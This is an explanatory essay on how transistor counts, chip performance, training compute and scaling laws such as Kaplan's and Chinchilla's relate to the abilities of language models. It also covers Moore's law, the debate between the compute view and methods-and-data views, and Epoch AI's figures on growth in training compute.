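# From transistor counts to language models: how hardware growth relates to new abilities

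## Counting transistors, parameters and training compute from 1954 to 2026

Transistor count is the number of transistors in one device, chip or chip package, and is the most common measure of how complex electronics are. The Regency TR-1 of 1954, the first transistor radio sold to consumers, contained four transistors, while a single AI processor of 2026 contains 336 billion. Language models, the programs that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, have grown over a much shorter period. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had about 117 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. By 2026 anyone could download a model with about a trillion parameters. Over the same years, language models went from continuing a paragraph more or less grammatically to answering exam questions and writing working software.

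Researchers disagree about whether more computing power brings new abilities by itself or whether better methods, more data and more money matter as much. They also disagree about whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. Both disputes depend on quantities that are easy to confuse, especially the number of transistors in a chip and the number of parameters in a model.

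### What a transistor does

A transistor is a component with three terminals, in which a small electrical signal at one terminal controls a larger current between the other two. When the output current rises and falls in proportion to the input, the transistor works as an amplifier, producing a stronger copy of the signal. When the input is at one of two extremes, the transistor either conducts or blocks current, so it works as a switch.

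The TR-1 handled a continuously varying signal. Its first transistor converted the incoming radio frequency to a fixed lower one, two more amplified the result, a diode extracted the sound, and the fourth transistor amplified it for the loudspeaker. A processor consists almost entirely of switches. Two switches in a row pass current only when both are on, which gives the logical operation "and"; two side by side pass current when either is on, which gives "or". Circuits built from these add, compare and store binary digits. Because the TR-1's four transistors and the processor's 336 billion do different work, the ratio of the two counts does not measure how much more the processor can do.

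The radio had only four transistors partly to keep its price down. An early prototype from Texas Instruments, which supplied the transistors, used eight. Transistors cost $10 to $15 each at the time, so I.D.E.A., the company that made the radio, cut the number to four so that it could sell the set for $49.95. Both companies knew that using fewer transistors made the sound poor.

### From four transistors to 336 billion

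The devices below mark out the series. The last column gives the average time per doubling since the device in the row above.

| Device | Year | Transistors | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regency TR-1 radio | 1954 | 4 | – |
| Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor | 1971 | 2,250 | 1.9 |
| Intel 80486 | 1989 | 1,180,235 | 2.0 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 2.1 |
| Intel dual-core Itanium 2, an early billion-transistor processor | 2006 | 1.7 billion | 1.1 |
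| NVIDIA Hopper | 2022 | over 80 billion | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 1.9 |

Many histories give 2,300 transistors for the 4004, a difference too small to matter here. From the 4004 to Rubin, the count rose by a factor of about 149 million. That is slightly more than 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every two years.

The Itanium stands out because Intel gave it a very large cache, which stores data on the chip itself, and repeating memory cells pack more tightly than the circuits that calculate. Most of the transistors in a modern microprocessor are in this kind of memory. In the last Alpha processor, which the computer maker DEC designed, the share was 90 percent.

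Hopper and Rubin are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations side by side. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, and AI developers now use them to train and run neural networks. NVIDIA puts Hopper at over 80 billion transistors. Rubin came out on January 5, 2026, with 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), published the same day. Hopper is a single die, or piece of silicon, while NVIDIA describes Rubin as two dies joined in one package, each about as large as a chip-making machine can expose at once. Rubin therefore has at most 168 billion transistors per die, about twice Hopper's number after four years. The rest of the increase came from putting two dies together.

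Transistor counts can also include memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports a further 2.5 trillion transistors in the memory stacks inside the same package. A hardware news site is not the best authority for this number, but it is plausible because 288 gigabytes of memory hold about 2.3 trillion bits, and this type of memory uses one transistor per bit. SiliconANGLE gives NVIDIA's figure for a full rack of 72 Rubin processors as 220 trillion transistors, which must also include the memory, since the processors alone account for only 24 trillion. In 2020 the company Cerebras made an unusual processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 2.6 trillion transistors.

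None of these choices changes the long-run rate much. The transistor count doubles every 2.1 years in a series that starts with the 4004 and ends with one Rubin die, every 1.8 years if the series ends with the whole package and its memory, and every 1.6 years if it ends with the Cerebras wafer.

### Moore's law in its two versions

The best-known description of this growth comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) counted components of every kind, including resistors and diodes as well as transistors, and looked for the number per chip that made each one cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50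 components per chip, a number that had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much in the next ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had indeed doubled about once a year since 1959, some 65,000-fold in all. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chip area and a factor of 32 to the higher density that finer lines and narrower spaces allowed, which together made 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Engineers had found ways to fill space that earlier designs used to insulate and connect the parts.

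Moore thought cleverness was nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. Chips would keep getting larger and lines finer, but those changes alone had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. He suggested that by the end of the decade the rate might settle at about one doubling every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law. The law is an observation about an industry, and firms used it as a planning target, so they partly created the trend.

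The gap between the two versions widens over half a century. If the 4004's transistor count had doubled every year until 2026, a processor would now hold about 8 × 10¹⁹ transistors, some 240 million times as many as Rubin. Moore's curve also followed each year's densest devices, which were memories. By comparison, the MOS Technology 6502, a popular processor of 1975, had only 4,528 transistors.

Moore's split into area and density also works for later chips. The 4004 measured 12 square millimeters, while NVIDIA (2020) gives 826 square millimeters and 54.2 billion transistors for its A100 processor. Between 1971 and 2020, area therefore grew by a factor of about 69 and density by a factor of about 350,000. The A100's predecessor, the V100, already measured 815 square millimeters and had 21.1 billion transistors, so nearly all of the increase from the V100 to the A100 came from density. By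 2020 a single die had almost no room left to grow, which helps explain why Rubin uses two.

### What more transistors do for performance

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs each second. Chip performance means the FLOP/s of a single processor. More transistors generally allow more FLOP/s, but the two do not grow at the same rate.

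From the V100 to the A100, the transistor count grew 2.6-fold. By NVIDIA's figures, the peak rate for the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that dominates neural networks grew almost as much, 2.5-fold, from 125 to 312 trillion FLOP/s, while the rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units rose by only a quarter. Transistor count and training speed diverged more from Blackwell to the next generation, Rubin. NVIDIA lists 208 billion transistors for Blackwell, and Rubin has 1.6 times as many. The stated training speed rose 3.5-fold, from 10 to 35 quadrillion FLOP/s, but the rate for 64-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units, which many physical simulations need, fell from 40 to 33 trillion FLOP/s.

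This is because of how designers use their transistors. In Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the work each matrix unit does per clock cycle but gave 64-bit arithmetic no such increase. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers also needs far fewer transistors than one that multiplies 16-bit or 64-bit numbers, so a chip can hold many more of them. The training speeds for Blackwell and Rubin are for 4-bit operations, which are less precise than the V100's 16-bit operations. All of these speeds are the manufacturer's peak rates, and real programs reach only part of them.

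### Parameters are data

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The stored numbers, called parameters, are mostly random before training. During training, a program shows the network one example after another and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the output.

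Transistors are physical parts fixed in a chip at the factory, while parameters are data that any computer with enough memory can hold, so there is no fixed ratio between the two. The same chip can run both small and large networks, and operators spread a network over several chips if it is too big for one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-1 takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes up 350 gigabytes. Holding GPT-3 requires eleven V100s with 32 gigabytes each, or two Rubins.

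The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the Mark I Perceptron in 1960. Its parameters were the physical positions of variable resistors, which electric motors turned. The machine learned to tell simple shapes apart. It had up to 512 adjustable connections to each of its eight outputs.

| Network | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | 1960 | up to 4,096 | all |
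| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | all |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | all |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion |

AlexNet sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and its win in a 2012 competition persuaded many researchers to take up large neural networks. The GPT models predict text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 and published the model's parameters for anyone to download.

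The last column counts parameters in two ways, total and active. GPT-3 uses every parameter to process each piece of text. Kimi K2.5 uses a design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 384 small sub-networks, the "experts", and a small trained network called a router picks eight of them for each piece of text. The total count includes all the parameters the operator must store, while the active count includes only those the model uses at one step and determines most of the cost of running it. Kimi K2.5 has nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active ones.

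The series has a gap at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4 or its later flagship models, so the later rows have to come from open models, which may be larger or smaller than the closed ones.

### Where the two series part

From GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in the spring of 2020, the parameter count grew about 1,500-fold, doubling every two to three months on average. Transistors per chip grew two- to threefold over roughly the same period, judging by the V100 and the A100.

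Even that overstates how much the transistors contributed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, a chip that NVIDIA had introduced in 2017, before GPT-1 existed. The larger model needed many more chips working together, and so a much larger budget, but it didn't need a denser chip.

Since 2020, transistors per package have risen about sixfold, from the A100 to Rubin, and total parameters have risen by nearly the same factor, from GPT-3 to Kimi K2.5. Nothing requires the two to grow together, and closed models may have grown at a different rate. The large earlier mismatch was limited to a short period when developers were catching up with existing hardware. An estimate of 2020 model sizes based on 2018 chips would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

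### Tokens, loss and benchmarks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token in a text, it takes −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token, and averages these values over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If that probability were one in ten, the loss would be 2.30, and a model that gave every token in GPT-3's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. Training lowers the loss, and researchers measure it on text that the model has not seen.

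It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. When loss falls from 2.3 to 2.0, the typical probability of the right token rises from 10 to about 13.5 percent, but this does not show whether the model can now add two numbers. To test such abilities, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. One common rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit.

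A benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a trained model to continue. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts some solved examples before the question. The prompt might list five English words with their French translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up from the examples applies only within that prompt.

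### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on training one model. Chip performance is a rate and training compute is a sum, in the way that speed differs from distance, and a slow chip can reach any sum if it runs long enough or has enough company. A simple rule estimates the total for a language model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the prediction, the training program works backward through the network. At each layer it computes how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the preceding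 layer. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the prediction did, so together they add 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing the tokens of a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

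A single V100 running at its peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s would take 80 years to perform that many operations. A thousand would take a month, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at their peak. One Rubin would take about three and a half months at its stated training speed, but that speed is for 4-bit arithmetic, which OpenAI did not use for GPT-3.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because the unused experts do no arithmetic. Kimi K2, the 2025 model from which Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. The rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; using the total parameter count would make the estimate some thirty times too high. Kimi K2 took more than nine times the training compute of GPT-3 with less than a fifth of the active parameters, because it was trained on about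 fifty times as much text. A parameter count without a token count is therefore a poor guide to training compute.

### From transistors to abilities

The claim that hardware growth gave language models their abilities assumes a chain of five quantities, each improving the next: transistors, chip performance, training compute, loss and abilities. Every step also depends on other factors. From the V100 to Rubin, the transistor count rose 16-fold, but the stated training speed rose 280-fold because the newer chips also used shorter number formats and better designs. Training compute depends on chip performance, but also on how many chips a developer buys and how long they run.

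The link between training compute and loss is the best documented. Researchers describe it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of parameters, data or training compute. This link can also shift through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute.

The last link, from lower loss to new abilities, is the most disputed. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and any one skill may affect only a few of them. Three-digit sums are so rare in ordinary writing that a model could go from failing all of them to solving most with little change in its loss. In 2022, researchers introduced the term "emergent abilities" for cases that seemed to fit this pattern, in which larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted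 it.

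## The view that enough computing power brings the abilities

Some researchers think a large enough neural network trained on enough text will pick up whatever abilities help it predict that text, so the developer mainly has to supply the computing power. They therefore think the step from lower loss to new abilities needs no separate explanation. The best-known statements of this view are two essays from 2019 and 2020, and its quantitative evidence comes from scaling laws.

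### Sutton's lesson from the history of AI

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason was Moore's law, or more broadly the falling cost of computation. He thought most researchers worked as if their computers would never improve, which left adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, he argued, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform the others.

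Computer chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves. Most chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and Sutton recalls that they dismissed the result as a win for brute force. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, singles out search and learning as the methods that keep winning this way.

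Sutton's claim is about methods that can use more computation, so it doesn't imply that computation is enough without them. The claim also only partly fits GPT-3, because OpenAI reached that model's size mainly by using more chips. Falling prices don't explain why OpenAI made that bet when other companies could have done the same.

### Gwern's argument from GPT-3

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the model should have changed the minds of researchers who expected diminishing returns from larger networks.

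Gwern began by arguing that the ideas behind GPT-3 were old. Neural networks go back to machines like Rosenblatt's perceptron, and GPT-3 used a design from early 2018 that he considered obsolete. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of internet text. It differed from GPT-2 mainly in being 117 times larger.

Unlike GPT-2, the larger GPT-3 could also follow instructions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern listed similar cases outside language. For example, programs trained on hundreds of video-game levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. That example involves more varied data rather than a larger network, but Gwern saw both as benefits of scale.

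The results showed no sign that the gains were ending. Gwern had expected the curve of loss against model size to flatten by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and he wrote that "the scaling curves still are not bending". He had been highly skeptical of this kind of argument when he first became interested in AI in 2004, and now admitted he had been wrong.

There was also plenty of room to train larger models. GPT-3 had taken only about twice as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million. He thought a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which large companies could easily afford.

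Gwern distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, simply training larger networks will produce more sophisticated behavior. In the weak version, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind, computing power is essential, but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence.

His explanation of why size helps was more speculative. A small network can lower its loss by memorizing common sums, because a table of answers is easier to learn than a general method of addition. But internet text contains too many sums for any table to hold. He suggested that with enough text and a large enough network, the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them all, and the network learns it during training.

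### The 2020 scaling laws

The curves Gwern relied on came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the kind of network behind the GPT models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Three formulas fitted the results:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

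L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance, and the compute formula also assumes that the developer splits the compute optimally between a larger model and more text.

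All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which lowers it by 5 percent whether the model is small or large. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few percent. The type of network mattered more, since LSTMs, an older design, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones.

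GPT-3 was a good test of these formulas because it was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to derive them. Its training compute was 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the third formula gives a loss of about 1.76. Gwern calculated a loss of 1.73 from the curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign in their data that the trend was levelling off, but they knew it eventually had to, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 reached a third of that amount of compute within months, and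 Kimi K2's estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about three and a half times that amount.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a team at DeepMind published the formula that most later work uses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They proposed:

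L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Adding parameters shrinks only the A term and adding text shrinks only the B term, so a developer who increases only one soon gains very little.

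Suppose a developer replaces a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens with one that is ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ideal predictor's loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
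| Loss from limited parameters, A/N^α | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.311 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 2.18 | 1.94 |

The larger model takes 100 times the training compute. Its predicted loss is only 11 percent lower, and the typical probability it gives to the right token rises from about 11 to 14 percent. However, the part of the loss above the floor E, which is the part that training can remove, falls by half.

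The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. Since C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a small percentage increase in parameters would lower the loss as much as the matching cut in tokens would raise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal.

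Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most new compute into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for every tenfold increase in compute. Many developers had followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind itself, whose Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann's team used the same compute budget as Gopher's to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

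This result supports the compute view in that it confirmed a prediction made from much smaller models, although DeepMind's researchers note that they had only two comparable runs at that size. It also counts against the view, because Gopher and Chinchilla had the same training compute, so the difference between them came from how DeepMind used it.

### Corrections to the formulas

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments the training program makes to a model. The program reduces this rate over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule of reductions for every model. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the loss a shorter run with its own schedule would reach, so Kaplan's method underestimated how well models perform when trained on less data.

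*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model, and many of their models were small. The paper used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, left the embeddings out of the count, and got roughly the same result as Kaplan's team.

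Chinchilla's own constants were also off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because the DeepMind team averaged the errors instead of summing them. The team confirmed this. The second mistake also explains why the team reported error margins so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

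With the new constants, the loss in the worked example falls from 2.17 to 1.97, a reduction of 0.20 instead of 0.25. The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters changes more. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used. The new constants give about 20, in agreement with the DeepMind team's two other methods, so the correction leaves the 2022 paper's central recommendation unchanged.

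Later work found further problems, mostly smaller ones. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that another of DeepMind's methods, which fits parabolas to models trained with equal compute, gives biased answers even on perfect artificial data. Applied to published data for Llama 3, Meta's open model, the method gives a model size that is slightly too small. They estimated that this wastes 6.5 percent of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that authors often leave out details needed to reproduce the fits.

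The limits on prediction matter more for the compute view. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the difference in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's formula with Chinchilla's. In one test the new formula cut the error on the most distant predictions to about a sixth of Chinchilla's, but in another it made almost no difference. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers fitted the existing laws to training in which text is plentiful and the model sees each piece only once. Those conditions no longer hold when a developer runs short of new text and repeats the old.

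Developers also have reason to exceed 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward, which is lower for a smaller model. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter.

No accepted theory explains why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan's team wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their formulas and could not easily tell when to trust them. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers one partial explanation, arguing that a language model has to store many more features of text than each layer has room for, so the features overlap and interfere. Wider layers reduce the interference, which would account for part of the gain from size.

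### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect scaling law would not predict the loss at which a given ability appears. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this themselves, writing, "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can be steady without revealing which inventions are behind it.

DeepMind could not have used the published formula to predict which subjects would improve from Gopher to Chinchilla. The formula gives the two models similar losses, 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, but its score in college mathematics was 32 percent, compared with Gopher's 37, and it also did worse in formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. A difference of a few points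 in one subject may be chance.

Gwern saw a similar gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He estimated that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further drop would bring. He answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody who did. But he mistakenly compared a loss in base-2 logarithms with one in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The same leap in ability therefore came with a smaller change in loss than he thought, which makes his question harder to answer.

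Defenders of the compute view reply that a model cannot keep improving its predictions without learning the skills that went into writing the text. Gwern, who called this the pretraining thesis, followed a model through training and measured its loss in bits per character. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the model still makes mistakes such as giving a woman the pronoun "he" or describing a dead character as alive. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits. To match them, a model would need common sense, logic and an understanding of other people's motives, because its remaining mistakes are in those areas.

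It is hard to dispute that a perfect predictor of text would need every skill that affects which words come next, since a model without one of them would predict some texts worse than it could. But Gwern himself found the thesis unconvincing before GPT-3 and called it "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". He noted that learning the harder skills might take more text than exists, or that a model might go on memorizing facts and never learn to reason.

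The argument also does not show which skills a real model will have, because any real model's loss will stay above the floor. Under the published constants, removing 90% of Chinchilla's remaining loss above the floor would take about five million times its training compute and more than 3,000 trillion tokens. Under Besiroglu's constants, it would take about 400,000 times the compute and 900 trillion tokens.

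Some of those skills, like three-digit sums, barely affect the loss. Gwern estimated that a good model's remaining mistakes add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, or about 0.0003 in the units of the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers have final losses about 0.02 apart, which is enough to hide such a change. Researchers have since looked for loss levels at which particular abilities appear. One theory treats the smooth loss curve as the sum of many small jumps, one for each skill.

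Chinchilla's results allow a rough check on Gwern's human benchmark. In 2022 its loss was 0.67 bits per byte on a large collection of web pages and 0.66 on philosophy papers, where a byte is one character of plain English text. Both are slightly better than the 0.7 that Gwern gave for people. The check is rough because the human estimate came from other texts and Hoffmann's team warned that some test text might have been in Chinchilla's training data. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored far above the 34.5 percent of ordinary human raters but well below the 89.8 percent of experts. In college mathematics it scored 32 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

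## The view that methods, data and money matter as much as chips

Training compute has grown through faster chips, more chips and longer runs. Only the first depends directly on better hardware, and it has contributed the least since 2018. Better methods and training text also matter. Researchers who emphasize these causes agree that scale helps, but they think transistors explain only part of the progress.

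### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimated yearly growth rates for all three factors among the models with the most training compute, starting in 2018. The rates multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each factor's share is the logarithm of its rate divided by the total.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share (rounded) |
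|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | 1.41× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Length of training | 1.53× | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65× | 1.294 | 100% |

Chip performance accounts for 0.344 / 1.294 = 0.27 of the logarithmic growth in training compute. Over five years at these rates, faster chips would multiply training compute by 5.6, longer training runs by 8.4 and additional chips by 14.

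The combined rate of 3.65× a year is lower than the 4.17× that Epoch AI gets by measuring training compute directly, because some models lack data on some factors. The split is somewhat uncertain. If the analysis started in 2017, chip performance would grow 1.6× a year and account for about a third of the growth. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth.

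More chips and longer training runs both cost money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5× a year. If both rates cover the same years, a dollar bought 1.43 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before, and higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

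In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5× a year since June 2017. Growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models in other fields. The 5× rate is not directly comparable with the 4.17 figure, because it starts two years later and covers only language models.

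Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for much longer. At 1.53× a year, a three-month run would grow to 25 months after five years. The magazine Asterisk pointed out in 2023 that the largest models already took months to train and that companies might not find it profitable to spend years on one.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Even the 27 percent for chip performance is only partly due to transistors. NVIDIA's GB300 processor of 2025 has 208 billion transistors, about 14 times as many as the 15.3 billion in the P100 of 2016, but roughly 200 times the performance by Epoch AI's measure. This measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip does not score higher just by switching from 16-bit numbers to twice as many 8-bit ones. One reason for the remaining difference is that the GB300 has circuits built specifically for matrix arithmetic,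 which the P100 lacked.

Memory also limits how much of a chip's speed a training run can use. Asterisk reported that peak processor speeds had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which memory delivers data had risen only 30-fold, so processors spend part of each run waiting for data. Software can shorten the wait, which means a better method can look like faster hardware. FlashAttention, a way of arranging a transformer's calculations so that the chip fetches data less often, tripled the training speed of GPT-2, although larger models usually gain less.

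The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Across all AI chips sold, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

Cheaper transistors may have contributed little to the gains in performance per dollar. According to industry figures in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. If so, the gains came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. In late 2025, the figure for Google's TPU v6e was 2.5 times that of NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes a large profit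 for NVIDIA.

### Rerunning a network from 1989

In one small case, an experiment can separate the effects of faster hardware from those of better methods. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network with about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0 percent of the test digits.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at the carmaker Tesla, rebuilt the network in 2022. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast as the original run. The faster computer did not make the network much more accurate. Its error rate was 4.1 percent, and the small difference from the original may come from details he had to guess.

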